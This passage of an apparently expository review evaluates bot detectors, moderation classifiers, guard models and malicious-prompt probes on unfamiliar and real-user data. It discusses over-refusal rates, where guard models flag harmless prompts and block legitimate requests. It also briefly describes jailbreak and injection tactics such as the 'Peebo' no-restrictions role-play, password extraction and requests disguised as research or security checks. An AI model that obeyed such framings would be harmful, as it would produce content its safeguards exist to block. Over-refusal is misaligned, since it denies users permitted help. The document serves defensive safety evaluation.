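The developers' argument is stronger on thresholds, because Botometer's website already warned users against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) wrote a tutorial for social scientists, *Botometer 101*. Cresci and colleagues advise trying several thresholds, preferring continuous scores to yes/no labels, and checking a sample of the results by hand. Researchers who ignored the warning share responsibility for the false positives. But the distribution of continuous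 scores does not by itself reveal what share of a group are bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that groups with the same share of bots can have quite different score distributions.

Botometer also gives a "complete automation probability". At a threshold of 0.25, which another published study had used, precision was 55% for all the accounts and 30% for German politicians and listed bots. Both results are consistent with good calibration, which implies only that at least 25% of the accounts above 0.25 are bots, so counting them all as bots would be a mistake.

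Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that version 4, released in 2020, improved on version 3. But they say that it still has too little training data in other languages and may still give unstable scores, and that it remains unclear what type of bot it identifies. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of bots during the pandemic, cites an AUC of 0.99 for this version. That figure does not resolve these concerns, because the developers built version 4 from many of the datasets that small decision trees can separate.

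The number of errors critics find also depends on what they count as a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them, by which they meant automated accounts that malicious actors use to manipulate public opinion. Cresci and colleagues reply that Gallwitz and Kreil classed accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, although many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot. By that broader definition, some of the alleged errors are correct classifications. The reply does not justify a study that used the broader definition to find bots and then described them as political manipulators.

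Botometer's developers write in *Social Bots* (2023) that the best solution for accounts unlike those in its training data is to label a batch of bots and humans from the population under study and train a new classifier on it. Researchers could also use these labels to measure Botometer's errors on that population, provided that the batch includes accounts with low scores as well as high ones. The developers concede that labelling is often not feasible, and suggest an existing detector such as Botometer as the next option.

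## Chat moderation tested on real user prompts

People write to chatbots differently from how they write on social media. They ask questions and give instructions, so a harmful message may be a polite request with no insult or slur in it. The first developers of chat moderation tools had mostly posts and comments to train on. Measuring how well the tools worked on real user prompts required someone to label a set of those prompts.

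### OpenAI's use of its own traffic

OpenAI was early to test moderation on real user text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind the company's moderation service, which checks text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Models trained on public datasets had done badly on the text OpenAI's systems processed in production. Markov and colleagues attributed this to differences in the text. Public examples were usually short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while production examples were much longer and contained few-shot prompts, in which the user shows the model several worked examples of a task. The categories in public datasets also didn't match OpenAI's.

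They therefore labelled production data, but only 3.4% of a random sample fell into any harmful category, so labelling at random would have been slow. They used active learning, which uses the current model's scores to help choose what people label next. The researchers scored a large random batch of traffic with the model, then picked some items at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some that scored closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the items chosen this way were harmful. The random picks also covered items that the model confidently scored as harmless.

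The next table shows how common some categories were in each kind of sample. The last three columns give average precision on production traffic for models trained on about 90,000 public examples, then with 69,000 synthetic examples added, and then with 60,000 labelled production examples added as well.

| Category | Random sample | Active learning | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
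|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Hateful | 0.17% | 3.09% | 41.7% | 55.1% | 84.3% |
| Hateful and threatening | 0.03% | 0.67% | 39.3% | 57.0% | 85.1% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 49.0% | 53.2% | 64.0% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 25.8% | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 6.3% | 8.6% | 62.1% |

All three models were tested on the same production sample, so prevalence can't explain the differences between them, as it could for the hate speech results from a random day of Twitter. The amount of data doesn't explain them well either. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the self-harm score by about two points, while adding fewer production examples raised it by more than 50. Part of the gain probably came from labels that followed OpenAI's definitions, since some of the public data kept its original labels.

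The individual scores may be imprecise. The production sample had about 5,500 items, and a random sample of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats. Unless the researchers oversampled harmful items, some of these scores depend on very few examples.

Unlabelled traffic also helped. Markov and colleagues trained a model on the public data while penalising internal features that differed between public text and 100,000 unlabelled production examples. This raised average precision for self-harm from 6.3% to 28.1%. The benefit mostly disappeared when the training data also included labelled production examples.

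The audit of the labelling was less thorough in checking for missed harmful items. For each category, auditors relabelled ten items that the annotators had marked harmful and ten that the model had scored above 0.5, and used the second group to estimate recall. Neither group could include a harmful item that both the annotators and the model had missed.

For privacy and legal reasons, OpenAI did not release the production sample. It instead published a test set of text from the public web and text written by language models. Other researchers widely use this set, which they call OpenAI Moderation, but it contains no production traffic.

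### ToxicChat

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, built a public test set from a random sample of prompts that visitors typed into the online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation, dropped prompts that were shorter than three words or not in English, and masked personal information.

Four of the researchers labelled the prompts, using a definition of offensive language from earlier work on social media. In a trial with 720 prompts, they agreed on 96%. The collection has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic. The researchers also marked jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. These make up 1.75% of the collection. One user asked the chatbot to pretend to be "Peebo", a fictional bot with no ethical restrictions. Another told the chatbot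 it was the novelist Stephen King and free to swear. Such prompts contain little that a classifier trained on abusive posts would recognise.

Lin and colleagues ran four existing tools on half of the collection. They also trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on the other half.

| Classifier | Trained on | Precision | Recall | Jailbreak attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Public data and OpenAI's traffic | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
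| Perspective | Comments, including Wikipedia's | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoberta | Tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | Posts from banned Reddit communities | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa | ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

The percentages in the last column for the four existing tools fit a total of 86 jailbreak attempts, of which Perspective caught one.

Perspective's recall was low partly because Lin and colleagues used the recommended threshold of 0.7. In the trial, a threshold of about 0.04 caught 47 of the 48 toxic prompts, but about 39% of all prompts scored above it, which implies a precision of 17%. No threshold would have worked well, but the 2.7% recall understates how much Perspective could detect.

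OpenAI's service had been trained on production traffic and still missed most of the toxic prompts. One reason may be that visitors to a research demo write differently from OpenAI's customers. Another is that OpenAI's categories do not include ordinary profanity or jailbreak attempts, so some of these misses were correct under its own policy.

To test the effect of training data, Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on reduced versions of several other datasets and tested each model on ToxicChat. F1 was 72.1 after training on ToxicChat, 51.6 after conversations with older chatbots, 28.4 after comments and 18.6 after tweets. The test prompts were the same each time, so prevalence again does not explain the differences. The model trained on ToxicChat had an advantage, because the same people labelled its training and test data. Its score also comes from a held-out split, so it measures performance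 on prompts from visitors to the same demo in the same two weeks.

### Prompts that skipped human labelling

Lin and colleagues collected 7,599 prompts in the first stage and labelled 4,668 of them as non-toxic without reading them, because their Perspective scores were below the 0.04 threshold. They labelled the other 2,931 by hand, and later another 2,756. Nearly half of the collection therefore has labels from one of the tools under test, which is a source of verification bias.

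The effect on recall is probably small. In the trial, one of the roughly 437 prompts that scored below the threshold was toxic. At that rate, the 4,668 prompts would include about 11 toxic ones, with an upper 95% limit of about 60, compared with about 720 prompts labeled toxic.

HateBERT's reported precision of 6.3% can't have been calculated only on prompts that people had labelled, although the researchers say they scored all the tools that way. About 13% of the hand-labelled prompts were toxic, and a classifier that caught 77% of those would have a precision of at least 10% even if it flagged every harmless prompt. A precision of 6.3% is possible on the full test half, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, but only if HateBERT flagged about 88% of the harmless prompts, compared with 77% of the toxic ones.

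### Recent guard models

Guard models have improved a lot since 2023, and researchers now often test them on ToxicChat alongside curated sets. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares many of them on ToxicChat and two curated sets. The benchmarking company partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models, but says it conducted the analysis independently. One of the curated sets, WildGuardTest, has about 1,700 synthetic and human-written items. The other, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts, all written by hand.

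The next table gives F1 scores from two other studies. The WildGuardTest column and the GuardReasoner row come from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* by Na (2026). The rest come from *Safety Reconstructed* by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), who developed LLaDA-Guard.

| Guard model | WildGuardTest | XSTest | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 88.9 | 94.6 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
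| GuardReasoner 1B | 87.6 | – | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | 90.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | – | 88.8 | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| NemoGuard 8B | – | 86.7 | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | – | 82.0 | 78.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | 88.4 | 79.1 | 54.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | – | 83.4 | 73.7 | 51.2 |

The gap remains when performance is measured by F1, and every model scores at least nine points lower on ToxicChat than on XSTest or WildGuardTest. But five of the eight models score about the same on ToxicChat as on OpenAI Moderation, so the gap depends on the choice of curated set as well as the metric.

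Prevalence could account for most of the difference from XSTest, which is 44% harmful, while ToxicChat is 7% toxic. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 92 at 44% prevalence and 70 at 7%, about the same drop as Qwen3Guard's.

Average precision gives a better check because it does not depend on each model's threshold. The table below estimates what each model would score on ToxicChat if only the prevalence changed, using the same bell-curve conversion as for French and Indonesian hate speech.

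| Guard model | XSTest | Expected from rarity alone | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 98.9% | 92% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.7% | 91% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.4% | 85% | 57.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 96.9% | 83% | 84.5% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 91.7% | 63% | 82.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 91.0% | 61% | 80.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 90.3% | 59% | 56.0% |

Five of the seven models separate toxic from harmless prompts on ToxicChat about as well as the conversion predicts, or much better. As with Perspective on French tweets, the likely reason is that the curated set has more look-alikes. Llama Guard 3 falls 27 points short of the prediction, and WildGuard falls short by less. The conversion is crude, but not crude enough to explain a 27-point gap. Llama Guard 3 may be worse at classifying real user prompts, or its policy may define harm differently from ToxicChat's.

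Small differences between scores in these tables mean little. Lek and colleagues report an F1 of 72.6 for WildGuard on OpenAI Moderation, while *wild guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, reports 81.6. According to Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they use the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software.

Classifiers with similar F1 scores at a standard threshold can also differ in ways that matter on traffic. Na compared GuardReasoner 1B, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, with Na's own LeanGuard, a smaller classifier that decides without writing out any reasoning. GuardReasoner had an average F1 score of 82.1 and LeanGuard 82.9, but at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless items, GuardReasoner caught 10% of harmful ones and LeanGuard caught 45%. When harm is rare, a platform usually has to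 operate near such a threshold to keep false alarms manageable.

### Tests of over-refusal

A guard model that flags harmless prompts makes an AI system refuse legitimate requests, which researchers call over-refusal. XSTest measures this with prompts such as one asking how to kill a computer process. Recent models can do well on it. For example, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8% for Arbiter, a new guard model.

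A classifier's false positive rate on harmless prompts that look harmful depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. Mozilla.ai measured a rate of 1.2% for WildGuard on XSTest. Lek and colleagues tested WildGuard on PHTest, a larger set of such prompts generated by a language model, including a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, and Granite Guardian 2B flagged 72%.

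Neither set estimates how often a guard model flags ordinary users. ToxicChat gives an upper limit, because a high false positive rate would be incompatible with the F1 scores. With P for the number of toxic prompts, F1 and the number of false positives are related by

false positives ≤ 2P × (1/F1 − 1)

with equality when the model catches every toxic prompt. At 7% prevalence, WildGuard's F1 of 70.6 means that it flagged at most about 6% of the harmless prompts, a quarter of its rate on PHTest. For Granite Guardian 2B, with an F1 of 37.9, the limit is about 25%. A developer who took the PHTest figures as forecasts for this demo would have expected several times too many false alarms.

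Recall can also be low on curated sets. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write more than 100,000 examples that break or respect rules from over 150 policy documents, with safe and unsafe examples covering the same topics. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 84 on cybersecurity but 5 on rules from the EU's AI Act, compared with 51 on ToxicChat. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 55 on code generation to 87 on finance. Some of the low scores are probably due to rules that the guard models weren't designed to enforce. The scores still contradict any general claim that guard models do worse on organic prompts than on curated ones.

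### Limits of ToxicChat

ToxicChat's prompts come from real users, but only from one unusual group. Vicuna was only weeks old, and many visitors to its free research demo may have been there to see what it would do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that traffic from ChatGPT or other large services would represent users better, but they had no access to it. Toxic prompts were about twice as common in ToxicChat as harmful items were in OpenAI's random sample, though the two definitions differ. ToxicChat also leaves out later messages in a conversation, where a user may gradually reveal a harmful purpose, and it was collected too early to include the long documents and agent tasks that people now give AI systems.

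ToxicChat's labels suit some guard models better than others. They come from research on offensive language, but developers now also want to block requests for help committing a crime, even politely worded ones. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for the models that need one, which prohibits bomb-making instructions and allows a consensual romance scene. ToxicChat's labellers did not use that policy, so a model that follows it correctly could still lose points.

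A high score on ToxicChat is also weaker evidence of transfer than it was in 2023, because developers now train on it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes models trained on the January 2024 version of ToxicChat, and rightly reports their scores on that dataset as in-domain results. A table that mixes such models with others does not compare them fairly unless it marks which ones were trained on ToxicChat. Some developers report no ToxicChat results. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, reports a new guard model's results on five other sets of prompts, including WildGuardTest and OpenAI Moderation.

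Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) first compared a large and a small classifier in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. The large model had an F1 score of 74 on WildGuard's data but only 21 on ToxicChat, and the small model had scores of 79 and 23. The large model's average precision on ToxicChat was 11%, barely better than the 7% of a random ranking. After training on a cleaned mixture of three datasets that included ToxicChat, the small model reached an F1 of 69 and an average precision of 74%. Its new score is similar to those of the guard models above, but it may have reached that level by learning what Vicuna's visitors wrote in the spring of 2023.

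## Malicious-prompt detectors tested on datasets they had not seen

Researchers can check whether a detector has learned more than patterns specific to its training datasets by leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it, as Hays and colleagues did with bot detectors.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested malicious-prompt detectors on datasets they had not seen, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. About 47% of the prompts are malicious. They include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that an AI system reads while working for someone else. The rest are harmless questions, instructions and emails. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and published the paper at a workshop, where peer review is usually lighter than at a main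 conference.

The detectors were probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Probes add little computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. Some AI developers now use probes in production.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, leaving 17, and then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test:

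1. Set aside one dataset, such as a collection of emails from the company Enron.
2. Train a probe on the other 16.
3. Use the probe to score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, then calculate one AUC from all the scores.

In ordinary cross-validation, by contrast, the probe has always trained on other prompts from the same source. The table compares the two tests for probes on four open language models.

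| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The last row contains a small error, since the two AUCs differ by 16.9 points. Pooling the scores may slightly exaggerate the gap. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and if one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC can fall even though neither probe ranks its own prompts any worse.

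Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison for each source. The next table gives the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probe. The last two columns use different prompts from the same source.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
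| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The losses range from about one point to 25 points and depend on the language model in ways that would be hard to predict. When a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of those injections, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

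### How the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe that recognises which of these 11 datasets a prompt came from can therefore label it correctly without assessing whether its content is malicious. Based on the published counts, giving every prompt the more common label in its source dataset would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling every prompt harmless. Ranking prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their source dataset would give an AUC of 0.97.

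Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Some datasets are easy to recognise. For example, every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message), which tells the model to protect a password.

Such a shortcut may explain the Enron result. With Enron left out, the remaining emails in the training data came largely from two injection datasets, one wholly malicious and the other 95% malicious, so a probe could easily have learned to treat emails as malicious. It flagged 17% of the Enron emails, compared with 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions.

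But single-label datasets can't explain the whole gap. The largest loss in the table is on Jayavibhav, where half the prompts are malicious, so the probe couldn't infer a prompt's label by recognising which dataset it came from. Over five datasets with both labels, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points. The probe may have learned cues that separate malicious from harmless prompts only within one dataset. The datasets may also have been labelled by different standards, as the hate speech datasets were.

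Some of the loss is probably a failure to recognise unfamiliar attacks. Leaving out Mosscap, for example, removes most of the password-extraction attempts from training. Fomin also left out whole categories. The probe's recall on the two datasets of plainly harmful requests was 71% when one at a time was left out and 45% when both were. A left-out dataset can be less novel than it seems if a similar one is still in the training data. Some harmless prompts also appear in more than one dataset, so leaving one out does not remove every copy.

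### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts in the probes. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and a large positive weight means the feature counts strongly towards classifying the prompt as malicious.

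The retention score measures whether a weight survives the removal of a dataset. For feature j,

rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.3 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15, so its retention score is 0.15. The feature owes nearly all its weight to the third dataset. If the three weights were 1.8, 1.7 and 2.0, the score would be 0.85 and the feature would look stable.

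Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its score was at most 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The threshold is arbitrary. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with a threshold of 0.7.

A low score also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. Mosscap accounted for six of the 14 shortcut features on Llama. Some of these may detect the repeated system prompt, while others may detect real attempts to extract a password.

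Fomin does not attribute the gap to these features. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either. They included giving small datasets more weight and penalising the model for using information that identifies the source. Their effects on left-out datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset caused the largest loss. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, which suggests that the information about a prompt's source overlaps with the information about its harmfulness.

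Markov and colleagues had more success at OpenAI with a penalty of this kind, but they had unlabelled production text to adapt to. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the developer has no examples from the target dataset.

Fomin's test shows that ordinary cross-validation on this benchmark overstates how well a probe will perform on a new dataset. The test does not measure performance on organic traffic, because the left-out dataset is also curated. Fomin acknowledges that the result could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about production. Real traffic has no dataset sources for a probe to exploit, but it probably also contains fewer look-alikes.

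### Comparison with guard models

Fomin also compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with two of Meta's models, PromptGuard 2 (a small detector of jailbreaks and injections) and Llama Guard 3. The next table shows the share of each kind of attack that they caught. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate on the harmless datasets matched the Meta model's. The probe never trained on the dataset it was scoring.

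| Attack | PromptGuard 2 | Probe at the same 0.4% false positive rate | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at the same 3.0% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Injections in emails and documents | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

At matched false positive rates, the probe caught more indirect injections than Llama Guard 3, but PromptGuard 2 caught almost twice as many as the probe. In the summary of contributions, Fomin incorrectly writes that probes lead both models. The probe's clearest advantage is on injections in tool outputs, which neither of Meta's models can process in the required format.

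PromptGuard 2 scored 100% on password extraction, but no harmless prompt in the benchmark has the Mosscap system prompt, so a detector that reacted to the system prompt alone would also score 100%.

The table also reflects what each model is for. Llama Guard 3 is meant to find harmful requests and does so much better than the probe. Fomin found a sharper contrast with ProtectAI's injection detector, which caught 74% of jailbreaks but none of the plainly harmful requests.

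That result helps to explain a figure in *GuardNet* (2026), which reports that ProtectAI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark overlapping with public data and 0.000 on 200 requests from the JailbreakBench dataset. The detector is built to find injections, but JailbreakBench's harmful requests mostly ask for something harmful outright, so it would probably have missed them whatever it had memorised. *GuardNet* instead treats the drop as evidence of memorisation.

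### Probes that learn phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test by training each probe on only one harmless and one malicious dataset. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. On HarmBench and AdvBench, collections of harmful requests not used in training, probes on seven language models detected between 0% and 43% of the requests.

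More varied training data seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes in this study caught at most 29% of HarmBench and 42% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different kinds of classifier.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find out what their probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original datasets. This shows that vocabulary easily separates these datasets, but not that the probes relied on it.

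A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts from two of the datasets while keeping their harmless meaning, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Since both versions were harmless, the change must have come from the phrasing.

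Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The test supports the claim about phrasing, with two reservations. First, they asked GPT-4o for harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals, and one of the examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A classifier might reasonably flag such a prompt as a disguised harmful one. Second, they report no test in which GPT-4o reworded the harmful prompts in the same way but kept them harmful. A probe that labelled every unfamiliar phrasing harmless would have done well on the reworded prompts, and the low recall on HarmBench suggests that these probes came close to labelling prompts that way.

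They did make the opposite error on XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions, flagging 40% to 80% of them.

The language models did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, their answers were correct at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models may have seen these well-known datasets in training, but the probes evidently failed to use information that the models had.

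David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combined the two approaches by adding a short instruction to classify the prompt and having the probe read the activations at the end of it. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high. Asking the model to sort prompts into "A" and "B", with no mention of harm, worked about as well, so David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probes detect harmfulness itself.

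### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A detector can have a respectable AUC yet catch few malicious prompts at the low false positive rates that platforms need. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) therefore also measured recall at fixed false positive rates in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They trained detectors on 694 prompts from three datasets, then tested them on 149 other prompts from the same datasets and on an unfamiliar set that combined HarmBench with ordinary instructions.

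The next table gives averages over three random splits of the training datasets. DeBERTa is a small language model similar to RoBERTa.

| Detector | AUC, familiar | AUC, unfamiliar | Recall at 5% false positives, familiar | Recall at 5% false positives, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.90 | 0.67 | 62% | 28% |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.87 | 96% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 0.99 | 0.85 | 94% | 52% |

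RoBERTa's AUC fell by 11 points and its recall by 37 points. A difference in the share of malicious prompts can't explain either drop. Akinrele and Gowda also report recall at a 1% false positive rate, but the familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts. One false alarm in that set would be a rate of 2.5%, so the recall reported for it at 1% is the recall with no false alarms.

They also tested LLM Guard, a toolkit that uses ProtectAI's detector, without training it on their data. Its macro-F1 on Qualifire was 72, compared with 73 for their best detector. On another dataset, where the harmless prompts contained words typical of injections, it caught only one of 339 attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

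These recall figures apply only if the developer can find the threshold that gives 5% false positives on the new data. In practice, developers choose a threshold using data they already have. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) shows that a poor threshold can cause many false alarms. A detector trained on one dataset flagged an average of 47% of the harmless prompts in other datasets. A new method reduced this to 33%, but the share of attacks missed rose from 17% to 26%.

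*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes Gate AI, an evaluation that sets one threshold for a low false positive rate and checks whether that threshold still works on datasets left out of training.

### A guard model on newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57 points. Young compares the 33.8% with the overall 85.3%, which understates the drop because the overall figure includes the new prompts.

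The published totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. The difference in the share of harmful prompts, about 62% in the public set and 93% in the new one, therefore doesn't explain the fall.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder. The public ones tend to ask for something harmful outright, while most of the new ones present the request as research, company business or a security check. A guard model could do worse on these without having memorised the public prompts. Young also concedes that the new prompts may favour attack styles that were expected to succeed.

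Some of the apparent misses may be defensible. In one new prompt, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's database. An employee should be suspicious of that message, but a guard model cannot check whether the vendor is genuine. Young reports high agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts. This shows that the labels are consistent, but not that the guard models' policies prohibit such requests.

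Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B, which had the smallest gaps, when new attacks are likely. They had the highest accuracy on the new prompts, at 50% and 51%, but flagging every prompt would have been 93% accurate. Both also misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard.

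## Misuse classifiers on live traffic at Anthropic and Google

A company can run a classifier on its own users' requests and count how many the classifier flags, which public datasets can't show. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several such counts for classifiers that screen for serious misuse, such as help with chemical weapons. Google has published results from testing cyberattack classifiers for its Gemini models on text that came partly from real users.

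### Training on synthetic prompts

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers mainly on synthetic text. Anthropic writes a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is harmful and what is harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry and describing common medicines. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions on the topics in both lists and answers them.

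The researchers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same request in many forms. They also add harmless text, which comes from outside contractors rather than production data. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

This method lets a developer respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples. But the classifiers learn from curated prompts, so the researchers needed real traffic to measure how often the classifiers would block ordinary users.

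### Refusals on test sets and on traffic

An early prototype classifier refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had set it to favour security over convenience for a test in which outsiders tried to get past it. A later version, which applied an improved method to the same constitution, refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues give no sample size with either figure.

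Anthropic measured a third version of its classifiers, which covers only chemical weapons, more carefully. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.55), or about 19 conversations beyond those Claude refused without them. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the classifiers' false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of traffic they block.

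The next table compares that result with results on three sets of chemistry questions. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. MMLU and GPQA are sets of exam questions, and the GPQA questions are at graduate level.

| Prompts | Blocked by the chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% more than without them |
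| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The highest rate is almost 70 times the lowest. A developer who looked only at general traffic would conclude that the classifiers affect almost no one, but they could often flag a chemist's graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues think this happens because the classifiers have limited knowledge of chemistry. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same rate of attack detection, which supports that explanation.

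The WildChat figure comes from 500 single-message and 500 longer conversations that a language model had judged to be about chemistry. The researchers describe the conversations as harmless but don't mention any check for harmful requests when explaining the selection, so some of the blocks may have been correct.

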